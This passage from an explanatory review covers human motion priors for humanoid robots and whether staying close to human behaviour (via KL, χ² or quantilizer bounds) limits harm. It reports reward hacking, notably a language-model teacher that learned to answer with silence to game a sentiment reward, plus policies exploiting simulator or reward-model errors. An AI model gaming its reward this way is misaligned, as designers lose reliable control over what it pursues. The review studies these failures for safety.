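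These biases plausibly affect trained controllers, but nobody appears to have measured whether they do. None of these studies trained the same controller separately on older and younger performers, or on left-handed and right-handed ones, and compared the results. Such a test would need to match the types of movement and the amount of data between groups, because a difference in either could also make the controllers behave differently.

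Rebalancing can give more weight to the few older or heavier performers in a dataset, but it cannot add people who were never recorded. Whether their absence matters depends on the purpose. A healthy young adult's gait may suit a delivery robot, but someone simulating pedestrians to test a car's brakes also needs to know how 80-year-olds cross the road.

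## Biases that come from the human body

Even accurate recordings of a large and varied group of people would be biased toward movements that suit the human body. People move as they do partly because of their muscles, tendons, limb masses and joints. A robot with motors has different energy demands and physical limits, so a movement that suits the performer may not suit the robot that copies it.

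### Muscles and motors

A walker has to redirect the body's mass from one leg to the other at every step. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* notes that these transitions account for much of the mechanical work and metabolic energy use in human walking. Tendons reduce the energy needed by stretching as the leg takes the body's weight and returning some of the stored energy at push-off.

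Suppose a leg has to absorb 40 joules at each landing and supply 40 at the next push-off. If the tendons store and return 30, the muscles supply only 10. A motor with no spring can produce the same joint angles, but it has to supply all 40 joules, minus any energy it recovers while braking.

*Humanoid Motion Scripting with Postural Synergies* (2025) compared the efficiency of human muscles and robot actuators by simulating people and a humanoid robot doing the same movements. Across 20 people and four tasks, the muscles were on average 3.3 times as efficient. The paper attributes the largest gaps, in movements such as jumping and squatting, to muscle dynamics and tendon elasticity. The figure is only a rough guide because both simulations left out contact forces, which matter a great deal in jumping.

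A robot can also walk with a human-looking gait while its joints share the work differently from a person's. *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits* (2026) found that a humanoid did much more work at the knee than people do and less at the ankle. The paper suggests that this may have let the policy stay stable and follow its target without high peak power at the ankle. It recommends springier feet and ankles, or a reward for pushing off with the ankle. That reward makes sense only if the ankle motors are strong enough.

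Some human habits do suit robots. When *ECO* (2026) minimised the walking energy of a humanoid called BRUCE, the robot developed straighter knees and heel-to-toe steps, although the reward had no term for either. Training also limited other quantities, such as foot clearance and foot speed at contact, so energy was not the only influence.

A style reward encourages human habits whether or not they suit the robot. The discriminator usually has no force data in its input, so two bodies making the same movement get the same style reward even if one uses four times as much energy. Only the task reward can reflect that difference in energy use.

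*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) shows how much a demonstrator's limits can slow a robot down. Skilled people controlled a robot arm through an interface that made their movements slow and segmented. A policy that imitated them took 100 seconds to pick up and place an object. The paper's method, which could search for faster ways to reach the same goal, took 12 seconds. These limits came from the interface, not the human body, but imitation copies both kinds in the same way.

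### A humanoid that ran at walking speed

*GaitSpan* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which human motion data made a humanoid less efficient. The paper's method uses no such data. It starts from a policy that can walk at up to 1 metre per second, which it leaves unchanged. At each step, it runs this policy with its internal clock at 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 2 times the normal rate, and learns how to mix the resulting actions for the commanded speed. A reward encourages the legs to compress and rebound like springs, and a second network adds corrections.

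Lin and colleagues compared this method with an adversarial motion prior on the Unitree G1. They measured energy by multiplying each joint's torque by its speed and summing over time. The policy with the human prior used substantially more energy at low and medium speeds, and about the same near 2.2 metres per second, the top of the training range. It also followed speed commands less accurately.

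The policy with the human prior kept much the same running gait at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 metres per second, and both feet left the ground at the same time even at walking speeds. The GaitSpan policy kept a foot on the ground when moving slowly, then took longer strides and spent more time in the air as the commanded speed rose.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the most human-like motion is not necessarily the most effective for a robot. That is plausible, but this comparison is weak evidence for it, because people do not run at 0.5 metres per second. A policy that runs that slowly is copying human poses at a speed where people would use different ones. In the standard method, the discriminator does not receive the commanded speed, so a running step counts as typical at any speed. Lu and colleagues gave their discriminator the commanded speed, which should discourage this mistake. Lin and colleagues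 do not list their clips or style weight, so an unbalanced dataset or mode collapse could also explain the slow running.

GaitSpan's reward has no term for energy or torque, so its lower energy use did not come from an energy penalty either. The reward does penalise departures from a default pose. On the G1, the weight for each arm joint is 5,000 times the weight for a knee. A shoulder 0.3 radians from its default angle reduces the reward by 0.225, while following the commanded speed adds at most 3. This penalty strongly discourages arm swing. If the policy with the human prior swung its arms as people do, some of the difference in energy came from the arms, and the designers had set the penalty on arm movement by hand.

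Escontrela and colleagues' robot dog, in contrast, used less energy with a motion prior. One likely reason is that the policy it was compared with had a reward that barely penalised torque, while GaitSpan built on a walking policy that already worked.

The data also differed. Unlike the humanoid's policy, the four-legged robot's had clips of several gaits and switched between them as the speed rose. The difference between the two bodies is harder to assess, because the G1 has as many legs as a person, the four-legged robot has as many as a German Shepherd, and both robots use motors instead of muscles and tendons.

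A researcher could isolate the effect of the human body by training the G1 once on human clips and once on clips optimised for the robot, using the same task reward and a prior that receives the commanded speed in both runs. Lin and colleagues did not run this test.

### Dropping the prior for some gaits

A designer who suspects that human movement is a poor guide to some gaits can switch the prior off for those gaits. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a robot that has two legs, 12 motorised joints and no upper body. They trained five gaits with the same network design and a reward of the form

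reward = b × task reward + (1 − b) × a × style reward

The table gives their settings, the most that style could add to the reward at each step, and their estimates of how often each gait succeeded.

| Gait | a | b | Maximum from style | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 95% |
| Climbing stairs | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 85% |
| Goose-stepping | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.18 | 97% |
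| Running | 0 | 1 | 0 | 96% |
| Jumping | 0 | 1 | 0 | 83% |

Wu and colleagues argue that the first three gaits repeat regularly and need only moderate joint movement, so human clips are close to what the designer wants. Goose-stepping has the strongest prior because its high, straight-legged kick is a matter of style. Wu and colleagues had few suitable human recordings of running and jumping, which need large, fast movements. They think a prior would discourage the robot from using the full strength of its motors.

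The paper's experiments hardly test this argument. The abstract states that selective use of the prior beat uniform use on all five gaits, but the results include no policy that ran or jumped with the prior. The main comparison is between goose-stepping with the prior and jumping without it. Because the two policies also had different rewards, the comparison shows that each could learn its own task but doesn't isolate the effect of the prior. The paper predicts that a prior would have turned running into something like a smooth, fast walk, but it does not report trying one. For the other three gaits, selective and uniform use both keep the prior, so only a difference in weights could give either an advantage.

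For the running and jumping policies, the designers added to the rewards some of the guidance that motion data would have supplied. The reward for running included following sine waves for the hips and knees, and the reward for jumping included following a script with five phases: squat, take-off, flight, landing and standing.

Other results suggest that a prior need not prevent fast or new movement. Lu and colleagues' robot ran with the prior still in place. In *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) kept the style weight fixed while training a robot to chase a ball and kick it into a goal. The recordings contained 76 seconds of walking in various directions and 30 seconds of kicks with the inside of the foot. When the goal was behind the robot, it pivoted on one foot and hooked the ball sideways with the other, a kick that was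 not in the recordings.

Wang and colleagues saw aggressive movements and rapidly alternating foot contacts during kicks in policies trained without the prior. They warn that such a policy can earn a high task reward in simulation by moving in physically implausible ways. They report no measurements of the forces involved, but their description illustrates the risk of setting the style weight to zero. The task reward and any script the designer adds then have to specify everything that matters about the gait. That is especially difficult for running and jumping, where hard impacts probably give a policy more opportunities to exploit errors in simulated contact.

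### Bodies without legs

Some robots cannot copy a human walk. *From Legs to Wheels* (Koo, Pyo and colleagues, 2026) adapts human motion to one such robot, the AI Worker, which has two arms, a vertical lift and a wheeled base that can move in any direction. The system divides three-dimensional human motion, estimated from video in the experiments, among these parts. The path of a walking person becomes the path of the base, and bending down to reach something becomes a combination of lowering the lift and moving the arms. If the person moves too fast for the base, the system slows the whole movement without changing its path.

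The system gives arm swing little weight during walking, which makes sense for a robot with no legs to balance. But in reaching, the path of the arms is the purpose of the movement, so the system needs a task label, such as walking or picking, to determine how much weight to give arm motion.

Koo and colleagues compared the robot's movements with features of the human motion, such as the body's path and the height of the hands. Their method had an average cost of 0.32 over nine movements, where lower is better. The cost was 0.40 with the lift frozen, 0.64 when only the base copied the person, and 0.76 when only the arms did. For the four walking and running clips, moving only the base did as well as the full method. The costs measure features that the method is designed to preserve, so they show that the division works as intended. Koo and colleagues replayed the movements in simulation and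 tried one on the real robot, but did not train a controller.

A discriminator trained on the arm angles of walking people would reward a wheeled robot for swinging its arms as it rolls. Designers have to separate the purpose of the movement from the side effects of having legs before they use the data to guide such a robot.

Robots with less extreme bodies can still use an ordinary motion prior. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) applied one to a humanoid whose body was constrained by its visual design. The paper mentions that human references are useful in practice because engineers can quickly spot faults by eye when the robot departs from them. This check becomes less reliable the less the robot resembles a person, because a departure may be an improvement.

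### References computed for the robot

Designers can also replace the human recordings with computed reference movements, as *ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does for the Unitree G1. Its program treats the robot as a single rigid body with forces acting at two feet, and finds movements that follow a commanded velocity with little rotation and small contact forces. The discriminator then compares the policy with these references over eight successive control steps, using velocity, angular momentum, foot forces and the timing of contacts, but no joint angles.

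For comparison, the team converted the same computed movements into full-body poses and trained an ordinary adversarial motion prior on them. They then pushed the simulated robot, changing its velocity by 3 metres per second. It stayed up in 91 per cent of trials with the prior on forces and momentum, 73 per cent with the prior on poses and 5.5 per cent with the task reward alone. Both priors made the robot harder to push over, whereas imitating human movement had the opposite effect in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

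The experiment suggests that poses alone leave out information that matters for balance. A discriminator that receives contact forces might also penalise an exploit such as vibrating feet more reliably than one that receives only poses. The experiment does not compare human data with robot data, because both priors used references computed for the robot.

Computed references also have biases. The simplified model has no separate limbs, and the designers chose the footstep timing for each gait. Lee and colleagues note that their method does not enforce natural joint movement, and they propose combining it with a prior on poses.

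### Reducing the style weight during training

A designer can start with a large style weight and reduce it as the policy improves. This makes sense if human data is useful mainly for finding a competent gait, which the robot can then adapt to its own body. *DAMP* (2026) uses a related method, dynamic reward interpolation, to balance the task against style in humanoid walking.

Suppose the reward is (1 − w) × task reward + w × style reward. A new gait that gains g of task reward and loses 0.75 of style reward raises the total when

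w < g / (g + 0.75)

A gain of 0.2 becomes worthwhile once w falls below 0.21, and a gain of 0.02 once w falls below 0.026. Stopping at w = 0.05 would therefore allow the larger gain and still keep the policy from adopting a strange gait for the smaller one.

As with a fixed penalty, an exploit that adds 0.2 to the task reward becomes attractive at the same moment as a better stride that adds 0.2. If the weight falls to zero, the final stage of training relies entirely on the task reward. The policy may stay near the natural gait because each update is small, but the reward no longer penalises moving away from it.

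### Style within a limit on task loss

Hand-made schedules and fixed weights have another drawback, which is that neither guarantees good performance on the task. Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, replace them with a constraint:

maximise the style value, subject to: task value ≥ c × best task value so far

The values are expected discounted returns, and c has the same role as in the definition of the near-optimal set. The method therefore searches that set for the most typical movement.

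Training starts with the task reward alone, and the resulting policy's average task value becomes the first standard. Training then adds the style reward, and an automatic weight balances the two. The weight shifts toward the task if the task value drops below c times the standard, and toward style if the task value is high enough. Whenever the policy's task value exceeds the standard, that value becomes the new standard.

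Wen and colleagues tested the method on the GR1 humanoid, which had to follow speed commands on flat ground, stairs and stepping stones. The reference motion came only from flat ground. With a fixed style share of 0.5, the robot imitated the reference well but failed on the stairs and stones. With no style reward, it did the tasks but moved less like the reference. The constrained method earned about as much task reward as training on the task alone, and it imitated the reference better than any other policy that could do the tasks. The results cover five training runs for each method.

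In a simpler test of c, a robot arm had to reach a target, and the demonstration followed a wavy path. With c at 1.0, the demonstration had no effect on the arm's path. At 0.9 the arm adopted some of the wave, and at 0.8 it copied the wave fully.

The team also tested the method on a real four-legged robot, ANYmal-D, which ran back and forth at 2 metres per second. Average mechanical work fell 14.5 per cent, from 1,337 joules with the task reward alone to 1,143 with the constrained method. The standard deviations were 515 and 450 joules, much larger than the difference, so the saving is uncertain.

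The constraint keeps unsuitable data from harming task performance, but it doesn't fix an unsuitable reward. GR1's task reward had at least seventeen terms, including penalties for sliding feet, a tilted torso and high torque. The best policy under such a reward is probably a reasonable one to stay close to. With a sparser reward, the first stage of training could find an exploit, and the constraint would then use that exploit's score as its standard.

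Suppose a natural gait earns a task value of 85 and an exploit earns 100. With c at 0.9, the policy must average at least 90, so it has to use the exploit in at least a third of episodes, however much style reward it loses. With c at 0.8, it can use the natural gait all the time. But if the 100 came from a stride that made better use of the robot's motors, setting c to 0.8 would let the policy give up that improvement to look human.

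This problem can be large. In Meta Motivo's evaluation, requiring 90 per cent of TD3's return would have excluded much of the behaviour that raters preferred.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not separate useful features of a demonstration from harmful ones. A designer can reduce the risk from the reward by watching the first-stage policy before accepting its score as the standard. This would reveal a robot that vibrates its feet, but might not reveal one that uses excessive force.

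## What staying close to human behaviour can guarantee

A penalty for unfamiliar movement might do more than keep a humanoid's gait natural. If people rarely do harm as they move, a policy that stays close to their behaviour might rarely do harm either, even when its reward doesn't mention the harm. This argument has four premises:

1. Human behaviour reflects wishes that nobody wrote down.
2. The data sample that behaviour fairly.
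3. The divergence between policy and data measures the features that matter.
4. A small divergence limits harm.

The last premise is mathematical, and a precise form of it holds for some divergences. The other premises depend on the data, the robot and the design of the penalty.

### Unwritten wishes

Recorded behaviour reflects people's bodies, mistakes and private purposes as well as any wishes they share with the designer, and some of it is behaviour that nobody wants. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, regularised simulated cars toward recorded human driving. When they replayed the recorded drivers' actions in their simulator, the cars left the road more than 12 per cent of the time. Noise probably caused some of these errors, because they had to infer steering and acceleration from recorded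 positions.

A guarantee against harm requires only that the harm is rare in the data, even if the data don't match the designer's wishes in other respects. For example, recordings of right-handed young adults may be a good guide to staying upright even if they are a poor guide to which hand a robot should use. The task reward can also correct some faults. Cornelisse and Vinitsky's trained cars left the road only 2 to 4 per cent of the time on the training scenes, although the penalty pulled them toward the faulty actions.

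Harm also depends on the body making the movement, so the relevant rate is how often the recorded movements would do harm if the robot made them. For example, a quick turn with the elbows out is more dangerous from a robot with metal elbows than from a person.

### Situations outside the recordings

A harm can look rare in a dataset because the performers had no opportunity to cause it. Someone recorded alone in an empty room never steps on a bystander, but that isn't evidence of how they would move in a crowd.

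The penalty also compares the policy with a model of the data, not with the people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* how much this can matter. Suppose people never perform some dangerous action, but an imitator trained on their behaviour gives it a probability of one in a thousand because the data cannot rule it out. A policy that copies the imitator exactly then has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the people.

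Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives simpler ones more weight. One such hypothesis is that people behave normally until some new event happens, and from then on do whatever earns the most reward. If the event has never happened, no recording is evidence against this hypothesis. Its weight relative to the hypothesis that people always behave normally then depends only on how much longer its description is. If the description is 20 bits longer, the weight is about a million times smaller, and a policy that follows it has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats (units based on natural logarithms). This limit stays the same however long the policy goes on maximising reward.

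More data helps very little. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as data accumulates, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

No real system is an ideal Bayesian imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same weakness in a language model, Mixtral. They trained it to play a teacher and rewarded it when a simulated student's replies had positive sentiment. They capped the policy's total divergence from the original model over each conversation. With a cap of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then also said nothing, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. With 10 nats it did this less reliably. Ten nats are enough to make a policy always do something that the original model does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000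 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's transcripts better than those of the 20-nat policy 89 per cent of the time.

This is evidence that a policy can exploit an imitator's uncertainty, although the model is old and the task is artificial. It applies to motion priors only by analogy, since a discriminator is not a Bayesian imitator. But motion priors can also fail on unfamiliar input, as Cheng and colleagues' frozen discriminator did when they reused it for another task.

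Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true model is in the set, staying close to this imitator guarantees staying at least as close to the demonstrator. The action probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, so no experiment has tested it. Asking for help is also impractical in some tasks, because a robot in mid-stride can't wait for an answer.

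### What the divergence measures

A policy can choose nearly the same actions as people in every situation and still end up in very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a simulator of diabetes treatment, where the written reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy in any one state took nearly the same actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

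Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often two policies visit each state and take each action there. They prove that this comparison can support a lower bound on what the designer really wants, and that almost no penalty on actions alone can. They measure the gap with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. If x occurs with probability p(x) in the data and π(x) under the policy, it is

χ² = Σ ( π(x) − p(x) )² / p(x)

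The table gives their results in three simulators, scored by a true reward that the policies never received in training. Higher is better, and each column has its own scale.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no further training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Written reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
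| χ² penalty on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |

Every penalty prevented most of the damage. The penalty on actions failed to improve on the reference policy in two of the three simulators, while the penalty on states and actions improved on it in all three. These results are for the best penalty strength in each case, which Laidlaw and colleagues could identify only because they knew the true reward, which a designer would not know.

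Motion recordings contain no actions, so a humanoid's designer has to match states alone. The guarantee for matching states alone holds only if the true reward does not depend on the action. If a discriminator does the matching, its input must also contain whatever determines the harm.

Contact force often fails this condition. Suppose a humanoid holds a rigid box between its hands. If the policy moves the joints' target angles further inward, the hands press harder but do not move. A discriminator that receives only poses gets the same input for a gentle grip and a crushing one, so it gives both the same style reward. The divergence between the two sets of poses is zero, whatever the difference in force. This also applies to the robot arm that pressed on a patient with 3 kilonewtons, if a gentle touch would have put it in the same pose.

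Velocities help detect a force when it changes the body's motion. An unopposed force of 3 kilonewtons acting on a 75-kilogram body for a thirtieth of a second changes its velocity by 1.3 metres per second, which would stand out between two frames. A discriminator that receives pairs of frames could therefore penalise a violent collision. It would still miss a steady squeeze, in which the forces on the two hands cancel out.

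The designer can add force to the discriminator's input if reference data for force exist, as *ADP* did with movements computed for the robot. Without such data, a hard limit on torque is more dependable than a style reward. The limit also restricts useful strength, so a robot that both lifts boxes and touches patients may need a different limit for each task.

### How closeness limits harm

We can give each behaviour a harm score that is never negative. In the simplest case the score is 1 for an accident and 0 otherwise, so the expected score is the accident rate.

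The strongest bound limits the ratio π(x)/p(x). If no behaviour is more than ten times as common under the policy as in the data, the policy's expected cost is at most ten times the data's. The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is designed to limit this ratio. It ranks the behaviours in the data by reward, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its frequency. Each remaining behaviour becomes 1/q times as common, so the expected cost is at most 1/q times the data's. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) adds that a quantilizer earns the most reward of any strategy that keeps costs this low.

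If 0.1 per cent of the recorded behaviour causes accidents, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an accident rate of at most 1 per cent. It reaches that rate only if every accident is in the top tenth by reward, which could happen if reckless behaviour earns higher reward. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 could then cause an accident every time, using the same data.

The bound also depends on whether the quantilizer chooses whole episodes or single actions. The factor is 10 if it picks a whole ten-second episode, but if it picks each of 300 successive actions separately, the factors multiply and the guarantee becomes useless. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated settings.

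The χ² divergence gives a different bound:

policy's expected cost − data's expected cost ≤ √( χ² × variance of the cost in the data )

The left side equals the average, over the data, of ( π(x)/p(x) − 1 ) × ( cost of x − average cost ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most the product of the two factors' root-mean-square values, √χ² and the standard deviation of the cost, which gives the bound. With an accident rate of 0.1 per cent, the variance is 0.001 × 0.999, so a χ² of 1 allows the rate to rise by about 3.2 percentage points, to 3.3 per cent.

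A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a χ² divergence of 9 from the data and a KL divergence of 2.3. The table shows how high a policy's accident rate could be given only one of these numbers.

| Known about the policy | Value | Highest possible accident rate |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio π(x)/p(x) | 10 | 1% |
| χ² divergence | 9 | 9.6% |
| KL divergence, policy first | 2.3 | 43% |

KL is the weakest of the three because it grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. But the optimal policy under a KL penalty has a stronger guarantee than its divergence alone implies. It multiplies each behaviour's frequency by an exponential function of its return, so if returns range from 0 to 1, no behaviour becomes more than e^(1/α) times as common. An accident rate of 0.1 per cent can therefore rise to at most 0.7 per cent with α at 0.5, or 13 per cent with α at 0.2.

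Rare disasters weaken the χ² bound further. Suppose one recorded behaviour in a million has a cost of 1,000 and the rest have a cost of zero. The expected cost is 0.001, as before, but the variance is about 1. A χ² of 1 allows the expected cost to rise a thousandfold, while a ratio limit of 10 still allows a tenfold rise.

Laidlaw and colleagues apply the same mathematics to rewards. They assume that the written reward has a correlation r with the true reward over the reference behaviour. A reward for walking speed plausibly meets this condition among recorded people, because almost everyone who moves at that speed is walking. Measuring both rewards in standard deviations over the reference behaviour, they prove that

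true improvement ≥ (1/r) × [ written improvement − √( (1 − r²) × χ² ) ]

If r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, the written reward has to rise by more than 0.6 standard deviations before the true reward is certain to rise. A designer needs an estimate of r to use this to choose the penalty's strength, and r is hard to estimate when the true reward consists of wishes nobody has written down.

### How χ² compares with *AMP*

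Laidlaw and colleagues estimate their divergence with a discriminator, as *AMP* does, but they penalise unfamiliar behaviour differently. Their discriminator learns the logarithm of π(x)/p(x), where π(x) is how common a behaviour is under the policy and p(x) is how common it is in the data. The penalty is proportional to the ratio itself, so a behaviour that is a thousand times as common under the policy as in the data is penalised a hundred times as much as one that is ten times as common.

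If the gradient penalty is left out, the lowest loss that *AMP*'s discriminator can reach is

2 − Σ ( p(x) − π(x) )² / ( p(x) + π(x) )

The sum has the form of χ², but with p(x) + π(x) in the denominator instead of p(x). This makes the penalty for behaviour absent from the data finite instead of infinite, and the whole sum can never exceed 2. If the data contain no accidents, even a sum of 0.1 allows an accident rate of nearly 10 per cent. *AMP* can therefore make movement look much more human without usefully limiting rare harms. Meta Motivo's discriminator also estimates a logarithm of the ratio, so a designer could turn its style reward into a χ² penalty by exponentiating it, but the penalty would then be very sensitive to errors in the network's output.

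### Extreme rewards

A KL penalty may also fail if the written reward contains rare, enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed rewards, where the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function. Suppose the chance that a reference behaviour earns more than t is 1/t³. A policy that earns more than 1,000 in one episode out of a hundred, and otherwise follows the reference, gains about 10 in average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. If it instead earns more than a million in one episode out of 100,000, it gains the same amount with a divergence of about 0.0003. The penalty almost disappears, and the policy need not be any better at what the designer wants.

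A bounded reward, such as those Tirinzoni and colleagues used, prevents this failure. An uncapped speed reward might be vulnerable to it in a simulator whose contact errors occasionally throw the body a long way.

Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models for language, and neither appeared to have heavy tails. They searched for inputs that one of the models scored unusually highly. Using the highest-scoring one in 1 per cent of outputs would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, with a divergence of more than 13 nats. They prove that a KL penalty can work well when errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, but they expect that real errors are not independent of it.

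### Driving among human drivers

Driving experiments test whether staying close to human behaviour improves outcomes that designers left out of the reward. In self-play, copies of one policy control all the cars. They can reach their destinations using conventions that human drivers don't use, such as driving in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) attribute the equivalent problem in games to underspecified rewards.

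In an earlier experiment, Cornelisse and Vinitsky rewarded a car only for reaching its goal and added a small penalty for departing from an imitation policy trained on 30 minutes of human driving. When cars drove among copies of themselves in the training scenes, they reached their goals 93 per cent of the time with or without the penalty, and collided in 3 per cent of cases with it and 4 per cent without it. But when one car drove among replayed human drivers in 10,000 new scenes, the penalty cut collisions from 27.3 to 14.7 per cent and raised the share of goals reached from 67 to 76 per cent. It also raised the share of cars that left the road from 7.0 to 9.3 per cent, perhaps because the human data contained that fault.

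Cornelisse and Vinitsky were unsure whether such a penalty can make up for the missing parts of a reward. The 2026 study repeated the test with 20 billion steps (about 63 years) of simulated driving and a reward that also penalised collisions and leaving the road. The table shows its results in 10,000 new scenes with replayed human drivers.

| Human driving data | All collisions | Collisions at fault | Left the road |
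|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of data provided most of the benefit. The share of at-fault collisions that were severe, changing a car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, also fell from 23 to 2 per cent. The regularised cars kept more distance and gave way more often. They took 6.4 seconds on average to finish, compared with 3.8 without the penalty. The slower driving lowers the return because the discounted reward favours finishing quickly, but it is probably closer to what a passenger wants.

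The most human-like policy in the study, an imitation model trained on 52 days of driving, caused collisions in 1.6 per cent of scenes, more than twice the regularised policy's rate. It scored 0.755 for realism, compared with 0.725 for the regularised policy and 0.680 for plain self-play.

Both studies penalise differences in actions, and Laidlaw and colleagues show that almost no general guarantee is possible for this kind of penalty. The improvement was measured in simulation experiments with replayed drivers who cannot react. On the 200 hardest scenes, the at-fault rate of the regularised policies rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent. Cornelisse and colleagues also describe a 2025 system, SPACeR, that produced human-like driving by regularising self-play toward a much larger imitation model.

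### Diplomacy against people

One test with real people used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory but need one another's help to win it. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) added a KL penalty to a program's planning to keep its play close to that of humans. At one penalty strength, the program predicted human moves as accurately as a pure imitation policy and scored much higher in games.

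Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the penalty to self-play training in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. They then ran 200 games without conversation between players. Each game had one program and six people, drawn from 62 participants, so an equal share of the score would be 14 per cent.

| Program | Use of human data | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
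|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Stronger penalty in training | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Weaker penalty in training | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Learns the best response to imitated humans | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. All three judged a version of Diplodocus the strongest and chose a version of it as the program they would most like to cooperate with. The scores have standard errors of about 4 percentage points, so Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the scores do not clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot or the best human players. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger.

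A program that began by imitating people still drifted away from human play when it was trained without a penalty for doing so. In games among programs, it scored 15 per cent, while both versions of Diplodocus scored 28 or 29 per cent.

When planning, Diplodocus modelled players as having a range of penalties for departing from human play. After the first turn, it chose its own moves using the weakest penalty in that range. BRBot had no such penalty on its own moves and still did well. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from predicting what people will do, which matters for a robot in a crowd but hardly at all for a humanoid walking alone.
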